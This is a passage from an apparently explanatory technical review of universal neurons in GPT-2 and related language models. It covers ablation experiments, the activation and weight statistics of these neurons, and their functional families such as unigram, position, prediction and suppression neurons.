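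The 4.74 percent share is about 1,750 neurons, and the 5.56 percent share is about 2,050. If 80 percent of the first group were still universal at 200,000 steps, about 350 neurons would have lost that status since the earlier checkpoint and about 650 would have gained it, for a net increase of 300. If 90 percent were still universal, both the losses and the gains would be smaller, but nearly a quarter of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps would still be new.

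Some of this turnover probably reflects only small changes in the neurons. More than half of the universal neurons have an excess correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, so a slight change in either model can move many of them across the 0.5 threshold. A neuron that drops from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as lost, though it has barely changed. Persistence may be lower in the middle layers because they contain more of these borderline neurons.

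The high persistence that Nandan and colleagues measure also doesn't show that universal neurons are especially stable. The 80 percent that stay universal is far above the roughly 6 percent expected if universal status were reassigned at random at each checkpoint. But neurons in general may change little after the first quarter of training, in which case most would keep their status, whether universal or unmatched. A more informative test would correlate each neuron with itself at an earlier checkpoint and check whether universal neurons change less than others in the same layer.

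### Removing universal neurons

Neurons can recur without being useful, so Nandan and colleagues used ablation to test whether these ones matter to the model's predictions. They ran the model on text with the chosen neurons' activations set to zero, which removes those neurons' contribution to each MLP layer's output. They left the weights unchanged and did not train the model further, so it could not adapt.

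The first version measures the damage in two ways. One is the rise in loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after ablation:

$$D_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\bigl(\ln p_t(x) - \ln q_t(x)\bigr)$$

Here $p_t(x)$ and $q_t(x)$ are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models give to token $x$ at position $t$. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and Nandan and colleagues average $D_t$ over all positions. Unlike the change in loss, KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed without showing whether they got worse. For example, if the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the ablated model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. The loss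 rises by 0.47 if the first token comes next and falls by 0.92 if the second does.

Ablating all universal neurons shifted the model's predictions substantially and raised the loss. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating all non-universal neurons produced minimal change at every checkpoint and in every model. They report the same pattern at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 and conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

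The second half of that result, that removing the non-universal neurons has almost no effect, is very hard to believe as stated. At 300,000 steps, about 34,760 of the 36,864 neurons are non-universal. Each has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, so together they hold about 53 million parameters, more than two-fifths of the whole model. Deleting all of them without retraining and seeing almost no effect would be a far more important discovery than anything about universal neurons, and people who compress language models would have noticed. The result at the 0.6 cutoff is even stranger, because the model would have to predict text nearly as well with only about 890 universal neurons, some 74 per layer, as with all 3,072 per layer.

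More likely, the control group was much smaller than "all". The methods section of the first version mentions "control (non-universal) neurons", which would fit a random sample the same size as the universal group, but it doesn't give a number. If Nandan and colleagues used such a sample, they plausibly found that removing about 2,000 universal neurons does more harm than removing about 2,000 others. An error in the ablation code is another possibility.

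The revised version gives a reason to doubt this guess. It reports the rise in loss both in total and per neuron removed, and dividing by the number of neurons serves little purpose if both groups are the same size. The division would make a comparison between unequal groups fairer, but it can also mislead, because damage doesn't grow in proportion to the number of neurons removed. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If removing 35,000 neurons raised the loss to that level, the rise would be at most about 0.0003 per neuron. A group of 2,000 neurons could exceed that figure with a total rise of less than 1. The larger group can therefore look unimportant per neuron even when the model can't work without it.

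A reliable comparison would remove many random samples of non-universal neurons, each the same size as the universal group and spread across the layers in the same proportions.

### The first layer

Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons one layer at a time. Ablating those in the first layer raised both loss and KL divergence far more than ablating those in any deeper layer. The researchers infer that universal neurons in the first layer encode particularly critical information.

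Position alone could account for part of this. An error in the first MLP layer's output passes through the residual stream to the other eleven blocks, while an error in the last layer's output affects only the final scores. What the first layer computes probably matters too. Gurnee and colleagues found that many universal neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium each respond to one particular token, and they suggest that the model uses these neurons to extend its token embeddings. If GPT-2 small does the same, removing them would leave later layers with less information about which words are in the text.

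A simpler explanation for part of the first layer's large effect is that more neurons may have been removed from it. Universal neurons average about 175 per layer in GPT-2 small, but the first version doesn't give the number in each layer, and the first layer could have several times as many as the others. The loss per neuron in the revised version is more useful for this question because the groups being compared are closer in size.

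The first layer may cause most of the effect of ablating universal neurons in every layer. If so, the whole-model experiment would show that a few hundred neurons near the input are important, but it would provide much less evidence about the universal neurons in the other eleven layers.

### Zero or average

Ablation usually means replacing a component's value with another while the model runs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that the details vary greatly from study to study. One way to ablate a neuron is to set it to zero. A common alternative is mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average activation.

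The difference is easy to calculate for a single neuron. Let its activation have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\mathbf{w}$ be its output vector. The average squared change in the layer's output is

$$(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 \;\text{ for zero ablation,} \qquad \sigma^2\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 \;\text{ for mean ablation.}$$

Mean ablation fixes a neuron at its average activation, so it removes only the information in the neuron's variation. Zero ablation also removes the neuron's constant contribution, which was present when later layers were trained. For a neuron with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean squared change in its output is about twelve times as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation (1.09 against 0.09). Much of the damage to the predictions under zero ablation could therefore come from shifting the residual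 stream away from its usual values, even if the neuron carried little information about the text.

For a neuron that is almost always off, it makes little difference whether ablation sets the activation to zero or to its mean. If the activation is 3 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all others, the mean squared change is 0.0900 with zero ablation and 0.0891 with mean ablation. Universal neurons tend to be like this, since Gurnee and colleagues find that they fire less often than other neurons in the same layer. Zero ablation is therefore a fairly reliable test of universal neurons, and their effect on the predictions is probably not an artifact of the method.

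Zero ablation is a harsher test for non-universal neurons. Neurons that are active much of the time have average activations further from zero, so zeroing thousands of them together causes the same constant shift at every token. Zero ablation should therefore have exaggerated the importance of non-universal neurons, which makes the minimal change that Nandan and colleagues report even harder to explain if they did remove all of them.

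Ablation can also understate a neuron's importance. Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, and a near-duplicate can serve the same function as the removed neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the ablation of single neurons. Removing all universal neurons together avoids most of the problem with duplicates, but it leaves in place any that fall just short of the cutoff.

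### Important to the model, or important because universal

Even with a sound control group, a large effect from ablation wouldn't show that recurrence is what identifies these neurons as important. Researchers can find small sets of indispensable neurons without comparing training runs. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* examines neurons that stay highly active across many kinds of task in a wide range of open-weight models. Removing an extremely small subset of these "keystone" neurons made the models' behavior collapse. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (2026) reports that masking a small set of critical neurons in models of around 70 billion parameters reduced their scores to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions.

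GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than these models and may have no neurons on which so much depends. But if it has even a handful, and they are universal, they could cause most of the damage that Nandan and colleagues attribute to the whole group. The other 2,000 or so might then be no more important than the average neuron. A simple way to check would be to remove a random half of the universal neurons and repeat this with different halves. If a few neurons cause most of the damage, removing some halves should cause almost all of it and removing others almost none.

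Larger outputs could also explain the damage. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights than their neighbors, and by the formula above, doubling the length of a neuron's output vector quadruples the average squared disturbance from removing it. A control group drawn at random from the same layers would still have smaller weights. Attributing the damage to universality itself would require comparing each universal neuron with a non-universal neuron in the same layer that fires about as often and has an output vector of about the same length.

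## What sets universal neurons apart: rare firing, heavy tails and large weights

Gurnee and colleagues computed eight statistics, including firing rate and weight size, for every neuron in one GPT-2 small model, one GPT-2 medium model and Pythia-160M. Four come from the neuron's activity on the 100 million tokens and four from its weights. In the table, $z$ is the pre-activation, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over those tokens, and $\mathbf{u}_v$ is the unembedding vector for vocabulary token $v$.

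| Statistic | Formula | In universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[z]$ | Far below zero |
| Pre-activation skew | $\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^3]/\sigma^3$ | Very high |
| Pre-activation kurtosis | $\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$ | Very high |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens with activation above 0 | Low |
| Input bias | $b_{\text{in}}$ | Strongly negative |
| Squared weight norm | $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ | Large |
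| Input–output cosine | $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \,/\, (\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\rVert)$ | High |
| Unembedding kurtosis | Kurtosis of $\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}, \mathbf{u}_v)$ over all tokens $v$ | High |

Judging by their activity statistics, universal neurons tend to be off on most text and strongly active on a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues expect this pattern from a monosemantic neuron, which should activate only when its one feature is present.

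### Percentiles within a layer

The table gives the direction of each difference but not its size, because Gurnee and colleagues mainly report each value as a percentile among all neurons in the same layer, so that layers, models and statistics can be compared. Comparing neurons within a layer also prevents a misleading result. Many universal neurons are in the first two layers. If all neurons there had long weight vectors, a comparison across the whole model would show that universal neurons have large weights, even if their weights were average for their layer.

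A percentile gives a neuron's rank within its layer, but not how far its value is from the others. A neuron at the 95th percentile of a GPT-2 medium layer exceeds about 3,890 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, but perhaps by very little. A percentile also doesn't show the value's sign, so in a layer where most input–output cosines are negative, a neuron at a high percentile may still have a negative cosine.

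### Rare, strong activations

Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values on either side. A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, whatever its mean and standard deviation.

If a neuron has a pre-activation of −2 on 99 percent of tokens and +6 on the other 1 percent, its mean pre-activation is $0.99 \times (-2) + 0.01 \times 6 = -1.92$. Most tokens are 0.08 below the mean, and the rare ones are 7.92 above it. The variance is $0.99 \times 0.08^2 + 0.01 \times 7.92^2$, or about 0.634, and nearly all of it comes from the rare tokens. Skew and kurtosis use the third and fourth powers of these deviations, so the rare tokens dominate them even more. The skew is about 9.8 and the kurtosis about 98.

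For any neuron that takes only two values, with the higher one on a share $p$ of tokens,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3.$$

The values −2 and +6 cancel out, so the kurtosis depends only on how often the neuron fires. It is about 8 when the neuron fires on 10 percent of tokens and nearly 1,000 when it fires on 0.1 percent.

Real neurons also vary when their feature is absent. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the example lowers the skew to about 2.4 and the kurtosis to about 17, both still far from the values for a Gaussian.

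Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is positive. Gurnee and colleagues call this "activation sparsity", so a low value means that the neuron fires rarely. GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is, so this is also the share of tokens with a positive pre-activation. It counts a barely positive value the same as a very large one. In the noisy example, the neuron is above zero on about 3.3 percent of tokens although its feature is present on only 1 percent, so more than two-thirds of its positive activations are noise. Activation frequency can therefore overstate how often a neuron responds to anything in particular.

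The negative bias helps explain the low frequency. Averaging the pre-activation over tokens gives

$$\mu = \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}} + b_{\text{in}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average normalized input. A strongly negative bias pulls the mean down, and the neuron then turns on only when the input matches $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ well enough to overcome it. That is useful for detecting one feature, because other features will often have a small component along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and the bias stops them from activating the neuron. The bias here includes a contribution from the normalizing step before the MLP layer, which has a learned scale and shift of its own. Gurnee and colleagues fold both into the neuron's weights and bias before they measure anything.

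Five of the eight rows in the table overlap so heavily that they are closer to one finding than to five separate ones. A negative bias lowers the mean, a lower mean reduces the activation frequency, and rare firing raises skew and kurtosis.

Gurnee and colleagues measured skew and kurtosis before GELU; both would be much less informative if measured after it. If the nonlinearity simply replaced negative values with zero, a Gaussian pre-activation with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 would produce activations with a kurtosis of about 23, so a neuron with no special trigger would look heavy-tailed.

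### Why most other neurons look Gaussian

Gurnee and colleagues find that non-universal neurons usually have a pre-activation skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as a Gaussian does. The likely explanation is the central limit theorem, since a sum of many small independent contributions is approximately Gaussian even if each contribution is not. The pre-activation is such a sum when the input contains many features, because each feature adds its strength multiplied by how closely its direction aligns with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$.

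Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) shows how quickly a sum of features approaches a normal distribution. If a neuron sums $n$ independent contributions of equal size, its excess kurtosis is that of a single contribution divided by $n$, and its skew is that of a single contribution divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose each feature is present on 1 percent of tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 95. A sum of 100 such features has a kurtosis of about 4 and a skew of about 1. With 1,000 features, the kurtosis is 3.1 and the skew is 0.3. If some features raise the pre-activation and others lower it, the skew is even smaller.

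We would therefore expect a neuron that helps represent a great many features to have a Gaussian pre-activation. High kurtosis is weaker evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, because it rules out a mixture of hundreds of weak inputs but not a handful of strong ones. For example, a neuron that responds equally to five unrelated features, each present on 1 percent of tokens, has a kurtosis of about 22 and a skew of 4.4. A neuron that responds to one feature present on 5 percent of tokens has a kurtosis of 18 and a skew of 4.1. The two would be practically impossible to tell apart by these statistics, although the first is polysemantic and the second is monosemantic.

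A monosemantic neuron can also lack heavy tails if its feature is common or varies smoothly. For example, a neuron that tracks only position, with a pre-activation that rises steadily from the first token of a context to the last, has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8. Some universal neurons track position, so not all universal neurons have the group's typical traits.

### Large weights

The models were trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero. Gurnee and colleagues reason that a neuron with large weights must be important, since training kept those weights large despite the penalty. They measure a neuron's penalty as $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$, which is typically high for universal neurons.

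A simplified version of training shows why this is plausible. Let $\mathbf{w}$ hold all of a neuron's input and output weights, and suppose that training minimizes the prediction loss $L$ plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$. When the weights stop changing, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the push from the loss, which gives

$$\lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 = -\,\mathbf{w} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{w}} L.$$

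The right-hand side is the rate at which the prediction loss would fall if all the neuron's weights grew by the same small percentage. If a neuron does nothing for the predictions, its right-hand side is zero and its weights shrink toward zero. The optimizers normally used to train language models rescale the gradient, which changes the exact balance, but a weight still stays large only if the gradient offsets the shrinkage.

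This equation gives the benefit of making a neuron slightly stronger, which may be small even if removing the neuron would do great harm. Universal neurons may also have large weights because sharp detectors need them more than neurons that respond a little to everything. To jump from −2 to +6 when a single feature appears, a neuron needs a long input weight vector or a feature that takes up much of the residual stream.

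Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest norms in GPT-2 medium were uninteresting, and that these mostly activated on the beginning-of-sequence token. That token is the same in every context, so a neuron that marks it provides no information about the text. The model may still need such neurons, as their large norms under weight decay would suggest, but they don't help someone looking for meaningful features.

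Such neurons probably don't account for the whole difference in weight norm. Even if all 105 universal neurons that respond to this token are in GPT-2 medium, they make up only about 8 percent of its universal neurons, too few to raise the group's typical norm.

The measured norm may also differ slightly from the one that weight decay penalized, because folding layer normalization into the weights multiplies each input weight by a learned scale. Every neuron in a layer shares the same scales, so ranking neurons within a layer should remove much of the distortion.

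### An effect on few tokens

Unembedding kurtosis is the kurtosis of the cosines between a neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ and the unembedding vectors of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Each cosine measures how closely the neuron's output points toward that token. Suppose the cosines are centered on 0.3 for 100 tokens and on zero for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. The kurtosis is then about 17, whereas a neuron whose output points in a random direction would have a kurtosis near 3. High kurtosis therefore means that the neuron strongly affects a small part of the vocabulary and hardly affects the rest.

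Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested whether this statistic identifies neurons that represent a single concept. They compared output vectors that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts ("concept vectors") with random neurons from the same layers of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama and 95 percent in OLMo. They also followed a newer OLMo model through training and found that kurtosis rose sharply early on, mainly in middle and final layers. High kurtosis therefore results from training, not from the architecture alone.

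The comparison is partly circular, because concept vectors are distinguished by the coherent sets of tokens they promote, and promoting a small set of tokens raises kurtosis. Ablation gives better evidence that these neurons represent concepts, since removing them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about those concepts. Kurtosis also doesn't measure whether the affected tokens are related, so a neuron that promotes 100 unrelated words would score as high as one that promotes 100 tokens for years.

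A low value means little in early layers, because a neuron there may write information for later layers to use without directly affecting the prediction.

### Could the measure itself produce these traits?

Any trait that raises a neuron's excess correlation will be more common among universal neurons. Rare firing is probably such a trait, because it keeps the rotated baseline low. The baseline compares the neuron with random weighted sums of thousands of activations. These sums should be close to Gaussian even if the individual neurons have heavy tails, and a Gaussian signal can't correlate strongly with a neuron that is off on 99 percent of tokens.

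For a neuron that is simply on or off, the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose it is on for a share $p$ of tokens and the mixture is exactly Gaussian. Their correlation is highest if the neuron is on for precisely the tokens where the mixture has its largest values. In that case,

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the threshold that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$.

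| Share of tokens on | Kurtosis | Highest possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 98 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 998 | 0.11 |

A neuron active on 1 percent of tokens passes with any maximum correlation above 0.77, even in the worst case. A neuron active on 10 percent could fail even with a perfect copy in every other model, if its baseline were close to the limit. For a neuron with Gaussian activations, the baseline could in principle reach 1.

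The baselines should be well below these limits, because a random mixture is unlikely to peak on the right tokens. Real mixtures are also only roughly Gaussian. The baseline formula doesn't put the neurons on a common scale before mixing them, so a few highly variable ones can dominate the mixture. Still, subtracting the baseline will tend to lower the scores of rarely firing neurons less than those of other neurons.

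However, subtracting the baseline can't create a match, because every universal neuron still needs an average maximum correlation above 0.5 with single neurons in the other models. The size of the selection effect therefore depends on how many Gaussian-looking neurons match well but are excluded only because their baseline is high.

There is also a reason to expect heavy tails in well-matched neurons without any subtraction. Dravid and colleagues model a matching neuron as a signal from one feature that both models share, plus interference from other features that differs between the models. If the signal's variance is $s$ times that of the interference in both neurons, the two correlate at

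$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The signal then makes up a share $\rho$ of each neuron's variance. If the interference is Gaussian, the neuron's excess kurtosis is $\rho^2$ times that of the feature. For a feature present on 1 percent of tokens, each neuron in a pair that correlates at 0.8 would have a kurtosis of about 64, compared with about 7 for a pair that correlates at 0.2. Close matches and heavy tails would occur together because both require one feature to account for most of a neuron's variance.

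To separate these explanations, one could take all neurons whose average maximum correlation is above, say, 0.8, and compare those that pass the cutoff for excess correlation with those that fail only because of their baseline. If many fail, and they fire often and look Gaussian, then subtracting the baseline has produced much of the contrast. If almost none fail, the subtraction has made little difference. A simpler check would be to rank neurons by maximum correlation alone and recompute all eight statistics. Neither check requires training new models, and Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and data. The answer matters for using these traits to find universal neurons in a single model.

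Dravid and colleagues' results suggest that one trait, high unembedding kurtosis, still appears when the matching rule subtracts no baseline. In the Pythia models, their matched neurons had a higher average unembedding kurtosis than the unmatched ones, whose average stayed close to that of a Gaussian, and the gap widened with model size. This statistic is computed from the weights alone, so the shape of the activations can't inflate it directly. But it is only one of the eight, and the pre-activation skew and kurtosis, which are most closely connected to the baseline, still need the same test.

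### Frequent firing and opposed weights

The input–output cosine compares the direction a neuron detects with the direction it writes. When the cosine is near 1, the neuron adds more of what it detected to the residual stream, and when it is near −1, the neuron removes some of it. Universal neurons tend to have high cosines for their layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found an unexpectedly strong link between this cosine and activation frequency. Almost all neurons that are active very often have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the model and have a low excess correlation, so they aren't universal. The cosines also seem to stay between about −0.8 and 0.8. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand either observation.

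One possible explanation is that these neurons damp a direction in the residual stream on all text, which would require them to be active on all text. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so a neuron whose pre-activation is well above zero on nearly every token behaves almost linearly, and its output is roughly $(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. If $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ points opposite to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, the neuron reduces the residual stream's component along that direction in proportion to its size. This would explain what such neurons could be for, but not why so few frequently active neurons do anything else.

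Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the same cosine in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Leaving out biases, such a neuron adds

$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

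to the residual stream, where $\sigma$ is GELU or a similar function. Gerstner and Schütze use the term "enrichment" for neurons that write roughly the direction they detect and "depletion" for those that write its opposite. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ was positive in early-middle layers and negative at the end. GPT-2 has its opposed neurons mainly near the start, which Gerstner and Schütze take as a sign that gated models are organized quite differently.

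Gerstner and Schütze again found something like the ceiling, with most cosines between neurons' input and output vectors clearly below 1. At a cosine of 0.8, 64 percent of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction and 36 percent lies elsewhere. They suggest that these neurons add related information as well as repeating what they detect. For example, a neuron might detect Ireland and write something closer to Dublin. The ceiling isn't strict, since one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has a cosine of −0.85.

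The link with frequency also appears in OLMo-7B. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model on about 20 million tokens and found a strong negative correlation between the cosine and how often a neuron's gate is positive. The neuron with a cosine of −0.85 fits this pattern, since its gate is positive on at least two-thirds of tokens.

The result is more surprising in a gated model. In GPT-2, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ determines both when a neuron is on and what it detects, so some connection between frequency and the cosine seems natural. In most gated neurons, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ is nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, so how often the gate opens need not be related to the cosine. The link persists anyway, which suggests that it comes from the neurons' function in the model. Damping would fit, because a neuron can remove a direction only while its gate is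 open. One could test this directly by ablating the frequently active neurons with opposed weights and measuring whether the residual stream's component along each $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ grows.

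## What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand to find out what they respond to, because statistics on firing and weights don't show this. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests for the patterns they saw. They also studied neurons' weights to work out how a neuron affects the rest of the model when it fires.

### Scoring a description

Each test applies a label that is true or false for every token, such as being all capitals, containing a digit or being a plural noun. Some labels come from the spelling of the token. Others come from spaCy, a software library that tags words with their grammatical roles. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once we know the label:

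$$R = 1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is the label (1 for true, 0 for false), $\beta$ is the share of tokens with a true label, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. Gurnee and colleagues point out that regression tree algorithms use the same measure to decide where to split data.

Suppose a label is true on 1 percent of tokens, the neuron's average activation is 8 higher on those tokens, and the variance within each group is 0.1. The gap between the groups adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 8^2 \approx 0.634$ to the variance, for a total of 0.734, so splitting the tokens by the label reduces the variance by about 86 percent. If the variance within each group were 1, the same gap would give a reduction of only 39 percent.

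For a true-or-false label, $R$ is the square of the Pearson correlation between the label and the activation. Therefore, if two neurons in different models both fire more on the labeled tokens and both score $R$ on the same label, their correlation with each other must be at least $2R - 1$. For example, two neurons that score 86 percent have a correlation of at least 0.72. Two neurons can also match closely without any of the several hundred labels describing them.

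The score drops quickly when a label is too broad. If a label covers 2 percent of the tokens and a noiseless neuron fires on exactly half of those, the score is only 49 percent. The tests therefore work best for clearly defined features, such as a particular word, and less well for topics.

### The families

The most common universal neurons are unigram neurons, which activate when the current token is a particular word or part of a word, and rarely otherwise. An example is a neuron for "on". GPT-2's vocabulary often has four tokens for a common word like this, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space, and neurons for the same word can respond differently to the four. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers.

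Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the embedding, even though it already identifies the tokens they detect. GPT-2 medium fits 50,257 token vectors into 1,024 dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and any direction that matches one token also slightly matches many others. A strongly negative bias filters out that interference.

Alphabet neurons are a kind of unigram neuron. They activate most strongly on the token for a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 English letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind.

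Another neuron seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. To look for more like it, Gurnee's team shifted every label by one token and ran the tests again. They found many, most often in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0). A previous-token neuron can work only after an attention layer has copied information forward from the previous token, which may be why these neurons are rarer at the very start of the model.

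Position neurons activate according to a token's position in the context, regardless of the text. Following a study of the OPT language models by Voita and others, Gurnee and colleagues measured the mutual information between activation and position, because activation can rise and fall several times and a single true-or-false label wouldn't capture that. They found these neurons concentrated in layers 0 to 2. The neurons are somewhat unexpected, since GPT-2 could have encoded the same information in its position vectors.

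Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features, such as negation, and occur throughout the model. Topic neurons (which the paper calls semantic neurons) respond to a subject or a kind of text. One activates most strongly on places in Canada, and many fire on any text that isn't in English. For topic labels, the team used the part of the Pile that each text came from, and topics that a statistical model found and the researchers named by hand. They consider their classification a best attempt that leaves many interpretable neurons without a category. They also don't give the share of universal neurons in each family, so readers can't tell from the list alone how many universal neurons are interpretable.

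### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates such as the 105 beginning-of-sequence neurons are puzzling, because one neuron with larger output weights could replace a group of exact copies. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* first suggests that weight decay encourages the model to spread a computation over several neurons. A simple calculation makes this less convincing. Suppose the nonlinearity were ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and is close to GELU for large inputs. We can replace a neuron with two copies whose input weights, bias and output weights are all divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Each copy contributes half of the original output, so the sum is unchanged. Each also has half the original squared weight norm, so the total penalty on the weights stays the same, and weight decay gives the model little incentive to copy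 neurons.

These models apply dropout to the output of the whole MLP layer. Switching off individual neurons at random during training could favor backup copies, but these models never do that. Some duplicates may instead be leftovers that were useful earlier in training and then got stuck.

The other two explanations assume that the neurons aren't true duplicates. They might all respond to one common feature while each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. Or they might form an ensemble, in which every neuron detects the same feature but makes its own errors. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging $n$ neurons divides the error variance by $n$.

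To choose between these explanations, the team found each neuron's closest neighbor in the same model by cosine similarity, separately for input and output weights. Universal neurons had much closer neighbors than other neurons, but very few were literal duplicates. This favors rarer features and ensembling, which both require the weights to differ, over copies made to spread out a computation, which would have parallel weights. The comparison doesn't rule out leftovers, because their weights needn't be parallel.

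A further test could separate the two favored explanations by collecting the tokens on which two near-duplicates disagree most. If those tokens have something in common, such as a second word that only one neuron responds to, the neurons differ in their rarer features. If the disagreements look random, the neurons are probably an ensemble.

Near-duplicate neurons can match the same neuron in another model, which may also help explain why GPT-2 small has a high share of universal neurons. Its weights are more redundant than those of GPT-2 medium or Pythia-160M.

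### Neurons that raise or lower the scores of tokens

The final residual stream is the sum of every layer's output, so multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output vector, $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$, approximates the neuron's direct effect on the logit, or score, of every token in the vocabulary. The approximation leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers and any change in the normalization before the unembedding.

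Gurnee and colleagues tested how universal neurons affect the logits and found three patterns. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a set of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a set of related tokens, such as all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two. For example, one raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't.

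The shape of the distribution of effects is enough to tell these patterns apart. The next table shows invented examples of the cosines between a neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding vector. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so each group of tokens in the table has that spread around its center.

| Neuron | Centers of the cosines | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
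|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 for all tokens | 0.0009 | 0 | 3 |
| Prediction | 0.3 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0011 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Suppression | −0.3 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0011 | −1.5 | 17 |
| Partition | 0.1 for half, −0.1 for half | 0.0109 | 0 | 1.3 |

High kurtosis identifies both prediction and suppression neurons, and the sign of the skew distinguishes them. Partition neurons have low kurtosis but high variance, because they change the logits of almost every token.

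Almost all universal neurons in the later layers fit one of these patterns. The team then computed the same statistics for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the model, until the last few layers shift suddenly toward suppression neurons. Because GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix might have produced this result, the team repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same thing.

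This second analysis shows that models trained from different seeds have similar proportions of prediction and suppression neurons at each depth. It doesn't use cross-seed correlation, and the proportions could be similar even if no individual neuron in one model had a counterpart in another.

Later studies found the same order in other models. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that, across 11 models, the number of prediction neurons peaks about 85 percent of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons then overtake them. In Microsoft's Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15 percent of a layer and suppression neurons 25 percent. Gerstner and Schütze also found both kinds mainly in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that run the same block of layers several times.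 The proportions of both kinds tend to follow those in ordinary models, and most looped models have these neurons mainly in the final layers, which run only once. One looped model, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block.

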